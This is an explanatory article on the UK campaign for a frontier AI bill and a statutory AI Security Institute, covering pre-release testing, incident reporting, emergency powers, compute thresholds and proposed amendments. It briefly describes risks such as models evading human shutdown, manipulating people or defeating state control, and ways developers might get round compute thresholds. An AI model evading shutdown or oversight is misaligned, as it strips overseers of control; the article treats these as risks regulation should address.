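# The campaign for a UK frontier AI bill and a statutory AI Security Institute

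## The 2024 pledge and the institute without legal powers

Safety groups, think tanks, MPs and peers are campaigning for a UK frontier AI bill. They want the British government to keep a promise from the 2024 general election to place legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. They also want Parliament to give a legal basis to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such systems. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill, and AISI could still examine an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

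### The manifesto sentence

The Labour Party, then in opposition, published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the 4 July election that brought it to power. Its commitment on AI models was a single sentence, which promised to make their development and use safe through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes. Computer Weekly quoted the regulation pledge in its report on the party's technology plans, and the *IT Essentials* column in Computing, another trade paper, located it on page 38.

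Labour's pledge of "binding" rules was a change from the approach of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which had asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, to apply five principles that had no legal force. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that legislation was likely one day, but only once ministers were "confident that it is the right thing to do", as quoted in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For the most powerful models, it relied on voluntary safety commitments by the companies, which no UK law enforces. These allowed the government's institute to test new models before the public used them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained before the election. Labour meant to keep the commitments and put them on a statutory footing, according to *What will the next UK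 government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Parliament would write them into an Act, and companies could no longer drop them at will.

Labour was also fairly clear that the duties would fall on developers, not on the hospitals, banks and employers that only use AI. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which has a far broader scope.

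Beyond that, the party left almost everything open. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) pointed out that Labour did not confirm which companies it meant. The ranking of the "most powerful" models changes every few months, so a bill would need a threshold that companies could check themselves against. The manifesto also listed no duties. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code obliging AI companies to share test data. But Bird & Bird found no account of the bill's contents in the new government's first legislative programme that July, or in the accompanying briefing notes. Labour gave no date for the bill either. A Parliament can last five years, so ministers could delay the bill for two years and still say they had not broken their promise.

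### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. A model that is good at writing software can also help someone find weak points in a hospital's or a bank's software, and its developer cannot easily remove that ability without making the model worse at writing software.

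Few companies can afford to build such models, and most of them are foreign. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models and are outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. The claim about jurisdiction is slightly overstated, since the Online Safety Act 2023 already places duties on foreign platforms with British users. But such duties are harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the country.

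Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. The AI Security Institute has measured how far they trail the leading closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, in skills useful for cyber-attacks. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A law covering only the handful of companies at the frontier would therefore govern a dangerous ability when it first appears, but perhaps only for half a year before open-weight models caught up.

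### The AI Security Institute

Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it took its present name. According to IAPP, its original mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government staffed it mostly with technical experts. Narayan (2026) put their number at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI.

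AISI's most important work here is testing models before their public release. A developer gives AISI's staff access to a model, and they check whether it has dangerous abilities and whether a determined user could get round its safeguards. The developer can then fix the problems they find. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament about the change of name, Kyle (2025) listed the dangers as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He put freedom of speech, bias and discrimination outside the institute's remit.

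*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also maintains Inspect, a free set of testing tools that several other national institutes use, and advises ministers. At the end of November 2026, it judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

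None of this rests on an Act of Parliament. Ministers created AISI by their own decision and can alter it in the same way. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved it from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and co-ordinates the rest of government. The public notice of the move was a few lines in a fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Ministers did not have to ask Parliament to amend any law about AISI, because there was none. (At the end of November the institute's own website still placed it in the old department.)

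Without an Act, AISI also needs permission to test. An unreleased model sits on its developer's computers, and no law obliges the developer to give officials access. A company can refuse, hand the model over only a few days before launch, or release it whatever the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an institute dependent on the companies' goodwill, an arrangement that only legislation could change. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise said that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear of an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

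AISI depends less on a developer's consent after a model is released, because it can download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one. But it then gets only the access any customer gets, and other people can already use the model.

The arrangement briefly failed in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The episode also complicates the case for a statute, because a British legal power would not have removed the American request, and the companies would have had to choose between following that request and meeting their legal duty in the UK.

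In October 2026 the government proposed adding new powers to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the proposal as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In early December it was still a proposal, and AISI still relied on companies' consent.

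### How a pledge becomes law

A manifesto promise has no legal force. To carry it out, a government must first find parliamentary time for a bill. Each session of Parliament usually lasts about a year and opens with the King's Speech. Ministers write the speech, which sets out the bills they plan, and the monarch reads it aloud. It is a statement of intent, so ministers may not introduce every bill it mentions and may introduce others. Before drafting a bill, they often hold a consultation, in which they publish proposals and invite companies, charities and the public to comment. This can improve the bill but can also take a year.

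Once a minister introduces the bill, both Houses of Parliament (the elected Commons and the mostly appointed Lords) have to pass it. Members debate the principle at second reading and go through the text clause by clause at committee stage. They can propose amendments at committee stage and at the later report stage. An amendment may change one word or add a whole provision, called a new clause. New clauses are useful to campaigners who have no bill of their own, because a sympathetic MP or peer can propose one to any bill on a close enough subject. Even if the new clause fails, a minister has to explain why the government refused it.

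A bill becomes an Act when both Houses agree on its text and the King gives his assent. By convention, the Lords do not reject a government bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise, so a frontier AI bill would have some protection in the Lords.

The Act may still leave much undecided, because Parliament often lets ministers fill in the detail through secondary legislation. These are rules that ministers make under powers in an Act, and MPs and peers can normally accept or reject them but not amend them. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but when IAPP published its guide in March 2024, the main duties were not yet in force because they awaited secondary legislation, consultations and codes of practice. This method is attractive for AI because ministers could raise a technical threshold without a new Act, but they could also leave their powers unused.

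A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and few such bills become law without its support. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced one in November 2023 to create an AI regulator. IAPP noted that members usually introduce these bills to suggest policy or put pressure on ministers.

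A select committee report cannot change the law. A select committee (which is separate from the committee stage of a bill) is a standing group of members, mostly backbenchers, who question ministers and outside witnesses and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply, normally within two months, and may reject every recommendation. *Guardrails for growth* comes from a committee of this kind, made up of eleven MPs (seven of them Labour) who examine the spending, administration and policy of the department for business and science. In November 2026 the report listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework, but it did not change AISI's legal position.

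### Ministers and departments

For the first two years of the Labour government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI. The Secretary of State, commonly called the Technology Secretary, led the department, and junior ministers handled particular subjects.

| Person | Office | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Keir Starmer | Prime Minister | July 2024 to July 2026 |
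| Peter Kyle | Technology Secretary, head of DSIT | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| Liz Kendall | Technology Secretary, head of DSIT | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Lord (Patrick) Vallance | Science minister in DSIT | July 2024 to July 2026 |
| | Chair of the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Since July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister in DSIT, responsible for AISI among other things | September 2025 to July 2026 |
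| | Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attending Cabinet | Since July 2026 |
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Since July 2026 |

Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and changed nearly all of this within the week. Kendall left the government that day (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), also records the departures of Vallance and of Kyle, who had moved to the business department in 2025. Vallance returned four days later in an advisory role. The government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that he would chair a new AI Taskforce, with a remit to use AI for growth and better public services.

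Burnham also abolished DSIT and the post of Technology Secretary. Science and innovation went to the old business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. Online safety went to the department for culture and media. AI was split between DBIST and the Cabinet Office. Narayan's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists "AI policy" among his duties at DBIST, and "AI Strategy" and the AI Security Institute among his duties at the Cabinet Office. This split doesn't make clear which department would sponsor a frontier AI bill, though Narayan would be involved either way.

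## What the bill was meant to require of AI developers

The government never published a draft of its frontier AI bill. The best evidence of its contents is what Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told companies, journalists and MPs in the second half of 2024. Outside groups wanted the bill to do much more, and one of them, ControlAI, wrote a complete bill of its own, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

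### Labour's short bill

The bill would deal only with the most advanced models, Computing reported. Kyle assured technology companies that he was not planning a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs and peers add every measure they want. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, cited press reports that the bill was meant to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into a separate public body.

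Under the bill's main duty, companies would have had to provide their models to AISI for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Kyle had also promised to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", a promise that the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney quoted back to the government in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) names the government and AISI as the recipients of the data, so "release" probably did not mean publication. Access to a model is more useful to AISI than a company's test results, because those cover only the dangers the company thought to look for.

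It is less clear which voluntary commitments would have become law, because there were two sets. Around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let partner governments examine their models before release, according to Tech Monitor. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. *The UK's new AI Bill*, by the law firm RPC, highlights their promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not mitigate severe risks.

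A law based on the Bletchley agreement would give AISI access to a company's model but would not stop the company from releasing it. One based on the Seoul promises could stop a release, but each company had set its own thresholds, so an official would have to judge whether they were strict enough. The Tony Blair Institute doubted in its paper that all the Seoul promises would translate easily into legal requirements. Kyle seems to have meant mainly the testing agreements. In December 2024 he told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the arrangement became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The tests would have stayed much as they were, but companies could no longer have refused them.

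Kyle did not say publicly how long before launch a developer would have to hand over its model, how much access AISI would get, whether AISI could delay a launch, or what the penalty for refusing would be. These details may not have been settled. One senior Labour source told the Guardian in early 2025 that there were still "no hard proposals", while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas.

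### Testing and risk assessment before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank concerned with the effects of data and AI on society, wanted AI law brought into line with the law on aircraft and medicines. In August 2025 it set five tests for the bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), they included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. Song (2025), in *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel*, interprets such think-tank proposals as meaning that regulators could require safety tests before deployment, and could have a system modified or withdrawn after launch if its risks were unacceptable. Such powers go well beyond Kyle's plan, in which AISI would test a model but, as far as anyone outside government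 knew, the company would still decide whether to release it.

The developer could also do the assessment itself. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), it would write a "national security case" before putting a frontier system on the market, explaining why it considers the release acceptable. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot give a novice useful help with a nerve agent. This would give officials specific claims to check rather than a general promise to be careful.

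The Tony Blair Institute paper proposes similar rules but leaves more to the companies. Well-resourced developers would have binding duties to manage and report risks, while smaller ones would be exempt at first. Developers would remain responsible for showing that their systems are safe, perhaps by paying independent assessors. AISI would write the standards for these assessments but would not have to carry them all out. Three large AI companies contributed to the paper, so it is a fair guide to what industry could accept in 2024, though it states that contributors did not endorse every point.

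Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) proposes compulsory risk assessments for high-risk systems in healthcare, law enforcement and finance. The assessments would cover bias, the origin of the data, possible misuse, unexpected behaviour and security weaknesses. Existing regulators would enforce a temporary code of practice requiring developers to document what a model is for and where it fails. These rules would apply even to a small company selling a diagnostic tool to hospitals, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised duties only for a handful of developers.

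The draft from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, would intervene earliest, while the model is still in training. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts if the AI system can use it without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against any material improvement in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage other abilities that might carry over into them. This last requirement would be very hard to meet for hacking because it is closely tied to ordinary programming.

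Ministers have so far kept testing voluntary. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan was asked in October 2025 about making pre-release testing compulsory and replied that AISI had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. By August 2026 he was still defending the voluntary system but would not rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

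### Incident reporting

Testing a model before release cannot catch everything that millions of users will do with it. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that studies extreme risks, called for a national system to collect reports of AI incidents. The system would monitor harm, co-ordinate the response to major incidents, investigate causes and spot early signs of larger dangers, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, suggested that DSIT start with the most urgent gap and eventually gather reports from all UK regulators. In September 2025 CLTR asked that the AI bill require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already recommended mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models (large models on which others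 build products) in 2023, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute sets three tests for AI regulation*.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. If a user got the model in the earlier example to give working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer would have to report it even if nobody made the agent. The agency could then co-ordinate containment and demand access to the model and its documentation to find the cause. The weakness of this definition is that developers write the claims, so a developer that claims little in its national security case will have few incidents to report.

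Under ControlAI's draft, much of the information would come from the companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers, who would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its machines to commit an offence under the Act. Suppliers who broke these rules would face a civil penalty, and anyone who deliberately hid relevant information could go to prison for up to two years. The draft also requires rules that reduce the legal risk for developers who report their own accidents, since they might well keep quiet otherwise.

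### Emergency powers

CLTR's 2025 report focused on what ministers could do after something had gone wrong. According to Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR wanted the bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models in a crisis. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers would otherwise have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old, and might pull levers only to find "that they're not really attached to anything". The report contained 34 proposals, including regular exercises for officials.

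Shaffer Shane acknowledged that this approach accepts "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want" and prepares for the consequences. It might cause less friction with Washington, since it puts few conditions on the models themselves. But nobody can carry out an emergency order for an open-weight model already in circulation.

ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary stop a developer's work with two kinds of order. A suspension notice could halt an activity that might contribute to superintelligence if the developer had broken the Act or was likely to. An emergency direction would not require a breach, only that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security and that the order was necessary. A direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. Ignoring either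 order could bring two years in prison. The draft has no special right of appeal, so a developer who thought an order unjustified would have to seek judicial review while its work remained suspended.

The government later became interested in similar powers. By September 2026, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

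### Penalties

Most of the proposals cover duties in more detail than penalties. The Tony Blair Institute paper would let ministers impose penalties based on AISI's evidence until a regulator could take over, though it warns that this might politicise enforcement. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a new regulator for the most advanced AI development.

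ControlAI's penalties are far heavier, because its main aim is to prohibit a technology. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The £18 million maximum would apply only to companies with a turnover below £180 million, such as a well-funded start-up with few sales.

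The same penalties would apply to automating AI research, which means letting AI systems set the direction of the work without a person's approval at each important stage. A developer could perhaps comply by having staff approve every stage, and inspectors would then have to decide whether they had really considered what they approved. Failing to take the prescribed training precautions would lead only to a fine, at a level set by the Home Secretary. The draft clause on this fine mistakenly refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 (UnHerd, 2026).

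| Proposal | Who has duties | Main duties | Powers and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's short bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Give models to AISI for testing | Never published |
| Tony Blair Institute | Well-resourced developers of highly capable systems | Manage risks and report on them | Penalties from ministers, using AISI's evidence |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | AI developers, including those of foundation models | Test before deployment if a regulator requires it; report to government | Regulators could have systems modified or withdrawn |
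| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AI companies | Report serious incidents | Orders to share information, act or restrict access in a crisis |
| *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* | Providers of frontier systems | Write a national security case before release; report incidents within 24 hours | Government investigation and help with containment |
| Centre Think Tank | Developers of high-risk systems in certain sectors | Assess risks; document uses and limits; report failures and near misses | Temporary code that existing regulators enforce |
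| ControlAI | AI developers and suppliers of computing power | Take precautions in training; keep records of customers | Inspections, suspension, fines, up to life imprisonment |

### Defining "most powerful"

A company needs to know whether it is covered, ideally before it spends money on training. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the easiest measure to apply in advance. A common estimate is:

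training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each parameter and token, the computer needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Many large models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

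6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵, and this model's total is twelve times that. It is also just over the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold, and the model would probably have been almost as capable.

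Developers also have better ways of getting round a compute threshold than stopping training early. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, passing on much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. The formula also leaves out later rounds of training unless the law adds them. A specialised model, such as one that designs proteins, may be dangerous in its field with far less compute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes separate defensive measures against the risks of biological design tools. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, used a training cost of $100 million, a threshold that spares universities and start-ups. But as training gets cheaper, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed sum.

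A capability threshold is closer to what people are worried about. The law would apply to models that can, for example, carry out a serious cyber-attack unaided. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and a half-hearted test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. In ControlAI's draft, the training precautions depend on whether someone with relevant expertise judges that a skill has improved, rather than on any fixed level of skill. Read literally, that would cover a weak model that had become slightly better at hacking, although the draft also requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk.

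Parliament could also apply the rules to a list of named companies. This would suit Labour's "handful" of companies, and each would know whether it was covered. The list would miss a new company until somebody updated it, and would also miss an established company that moved its work into a new subsidiary. Naming companies in the Act itself could also make the bill hybrid, which would mean a slower procedure in which the affected companies can petition Parliament against it. Letting ministers designate companies under criteria in the Act would be simpler. ControlAI proposes this for suppliers of computing power. The Home Secretary would have to give each supplier reasons, publish the list and review it every year.

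The Tony Blair Institute wanted a combination of measures that officials could update with expert advice, and thought it premature to write any number into an Act. For instance, compute could determine which companies must notify the government before training, and test results could determine which of those have heavier duties. This flexibility would suit a fast-moving technology, but MPs would be voting on a bill without knowing which companies it covered.

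### Binding companies based abroad

Parliament can pass laws about what companies do in other countries, but British officials cannot search an office in San Francisco or seize servers in Hangzhou. A UK law therefore has to base its duties on a company's connection to Britain. It could cover any company that offers a model to British users, employs researchers here or trains its models in British data centres. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so the government could at least question their staff and collect fines from some of their assets. Most Chinese developers of open-weight models have very little in Britain. The government could put duties on the British companies that host or sell those models, but those duties would not cover someone who downloads one at home.

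The Tony Blair Institute considers fines, delays to a model's release, and exclusion from government contracts or from British resources such as UK Biobank, a large store of health data, but it is not very optimistic about these measures. It says fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour and Britain could hardly block a release worldwide on its own. Keeping a model out of Britain would do little for safety, because a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The institute also fears that if Britain demands deep access to models, other governments will ask for the same, which would increase the risk of leaks. It recommends that the UK accept safety tests from other countries that have signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. That would spare companies repeated testing, but British ministers would have to trust the results.

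Dependence on foreign technology limits emergency powers as well. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed a proposed power to shut down dangerous systems but said that Britain also had to address its lack of technological sovereignty. He has a commercial interest in that argument because Civo competes with the big American cloud companies, but if hospitals and banks have built their services on an American model, a minister who restricts access to it cuts them off too.

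ControlAI's draft carries severe penalties, but it creates an offence only where a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in the UK. Researchers in London who directed a training run in an American data centre would probably be covered, while a company that did everything in Texas would commit no offence. The draft relies on diplomacy to deal with such companies, requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Pinsent Masons noted in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce one in the US Senate, but thought it unlikely to progress given the Trump administration's support for AI development.

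## What a statutory footing would change for the AI Security Institute

Most campaigners wanted Parliament to put AISI on a statutory footing, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. The phrase means only that an Act sets out a body's existence, duties or powers. An Act could make AISI independent of ministers without giving it the power to demand access to any model, or it could let AISI stop a release while keeping it as a team inside the Cabinet Office.

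### Four reforms under one name

The mildest reform would make AISI a separate legal body. An Act would set out its purpose and probably give it a board and a duty to report to Parliament. Ministers could then no longer close it or change its remit on their own. Parliament did this in 2022 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. Like that agency, AISI would gain no power over companies. It would not be fully independent either, since ministers usually appoint the chair of such a body and set its budget.

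A founding Act could also make AISI more answerable to MPs. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and then proposed a date when members would be away. Parliament could require annual reports and accounts from AISI, though an Act would be an indirect way to get faster replies.

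For AISI's testers, a power to demand models and information would matter more. The law would have to state when a developer must hand over a model and what kind of access it must give. Testers learn more from a version without its safeguards than from typing questions into the finished product, because it shows what the model could do if someone got round them. A developer's own records may also reveal failures that a few weeks of outside testing would miss. At present companies largely decide what outsiders can see and publish. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

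Parliament could give this power to someone other than AISI. According to Smith, the government's October 2026 proposal for the cyber bill would let the government inspect companies and require them to test their models, and let politicians sanction those that refused. AISI could then do the technical work for the government without a statutory footing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes apparently the same proposal, an amendment tabled on 19 October, in milder terms. In that account, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen, and ministers would consult industry and make secondary legislation later.

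A more ambitious reform would make AISI a regulator, with power to set standards, inspect companies and penalise those that fall short. In a briefing written before the government abolished DSIT, ControlAI proposed making AISI "an independent AI regulator" under that department to enforce safety standards for frontier models. It is unclear how independent a regulator under a department would be. Many British regulators have a sponsoring department and still make their own decisions on individual companies, but only because an Act gives them that power.

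The alternative is to create a separate regulator and keep AISI as its technical adviser. AISI would test a model and report its findings, and the regulator would decide what the company had to do. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, one independent research group wanted a dedicated regulator able to compel access to models, set conditions for their public release and intervene when harm emerged. Britain already divides responsibility for cyber security in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations and helps them after an attack, while other bodies, including the data protection regulator, can fine them.

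### What Kyle promised

In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the AI bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He said this independence would leave AISI free to act in the interests of British citizens. Kyle spoke fairly well of the voluntary agreements and did not present the bill as a response to bad behaviour by the companies.

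None of this was a promise that AISI would regulate anyone. ControlAI's briefing notes that Kyle had promised to make the commitments mandatory, and that the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on AI and growth, had promised to make AISI a statutory body. The briefing treats the second promise as support for turning AISI into a regulator. That inference is weak, because a statutory body can be limited to research. Kyle also assured MPs in December 2024 that safety testing would not become stricter, which suggests that he was not planning a new enforcement agency.

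His two promises also depended on each other more than he acknowledged. An independent AISI without a right of access might have less to offer a reluctant company than a minister, who can discuss visas, data centres and government contracts. If AISI had a right of access but stayed inside a department, a minister anxious about an investment could ask it not to use that right.

### Lord Clement-Jones's clause

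Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, drafted the most explicit proposal to make AISI a regulator. His new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes it among the amendments peers had put forward by 26 August.

The clause would require the Secretary of State to ensure that AISI had powers over frontier AI systems. AISI could set safety standards for these systems and keep the standards under review. It could inspect the systems, and the practices of anyone developing or deploying them, to check whether they met the standards. If a system did not meet them, AISI could require its provider or operator to take remedial action, such as restricting or suspending the system.

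AISI could use these powers only where an AI model's abilities created a "material risk" to the security or resilience of the computer systems behind essential activities. The risk could include catastrophic harm or harm to national security, but only if it was "arising from a failure or compromise of such systems". The powers would therefore cover a model that could break into a water company's computers, but probably not one that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent, unless the danger somehow came about through a failure of those systems. Clement-Jones had little choice about this limit, because an amendment has to be relevant to the bill it would change, and this bill is about network security.

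Ministers would have to settle much of the rest through secondary legislation. They would define a frontier AI system by the computing power used in training, its capabilities or anything else they thought appropriate, and AISI could not use its inspection powers until they had done so. They would also have to set procedures for notice, representations, appeal and enforcement. The clause contains no fine or criminal offence, so the penalty for defying AISI would depend on those rules. It also sets no deadline for making the rules, although several other new clauses on the same list give ministers six months.

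A companion amendment, number 98 in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would add these rules to a list in clause 42 of the bill, apparently to stop ministers from making them without a vote in both Houses.

The clause would not make AISI more independent. It would not create AISI as a legal body, appoint a board or protect its budget. It would give the powers to AISI "or any successor or replacement body" that the Secretary of State designated, so a minister could still abolish AISI and transfer the powers to another body. A minister who preferred a separate regulator might try to use that wording to set one up.

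Other peers proposed giving AISI individual regulatory tasks. Lord Tarassenko's amendment sought to make certain digital companies follow guidance from AISI as well as the data protection regulator. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted AISI to be able to ask some companies for further reports after a cyber incident. A clause from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, went much further and was also signed by Harding and Clement-Jones. It listed "red lines", such as evading human shutdown or supporting the development of chemical weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure. AISI would have to assess and approve an AI product before anyone could make it available in the UK.

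Kidron's approach amounts to licensing, because a company would need AISI's approval before proceeding, whereas Clement-Jones would have AISI step in when it had grounds for concern. Her clause would also require proof that a product is "not capable" of crossing the red lines. Testing cannot prove this, because it can miss abilities a model has. AISI would have to reject almost every powerful model or approve models on weaker evidence than the clause requires. The clause would also cover only AI products that count as "relevant digital services" under existing cyber rules, and Kidron and Clement-Jones had tabled a separate amendment to find out whether generative AI counted.

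### When a developer refuses

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that, by the 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, contrary to what the companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit.

| Legal position | Response to the refusal | If tests then reveal a serious danger |
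|---|---|---|
| No statute, as in December 2026 | Ministers try to persuade the company | The company decides whether to release |
| AISI independent, with no new powers | AISI can name the company without asking a minister | The company decides |
| Power to demand models | The company must comply or face a penalty | The company decides, but officials know of the danger |
| AISI as regulator | AISI demands access, or withholds approval | AISI can restrict or suspend the model |
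| Separate regulator, with AISI as adviser | The regulator demands access and AISI tests | The regulator decides, using AISI's findings |

Persuasion can secure access for AISI. After an American request in September 2026 cut off its access, British ministers held talks with the companies and the US government, including at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But ministers cannot repeat that diplomatic effort for every release, and a company three weeks from launch can delay talks until its model is out.

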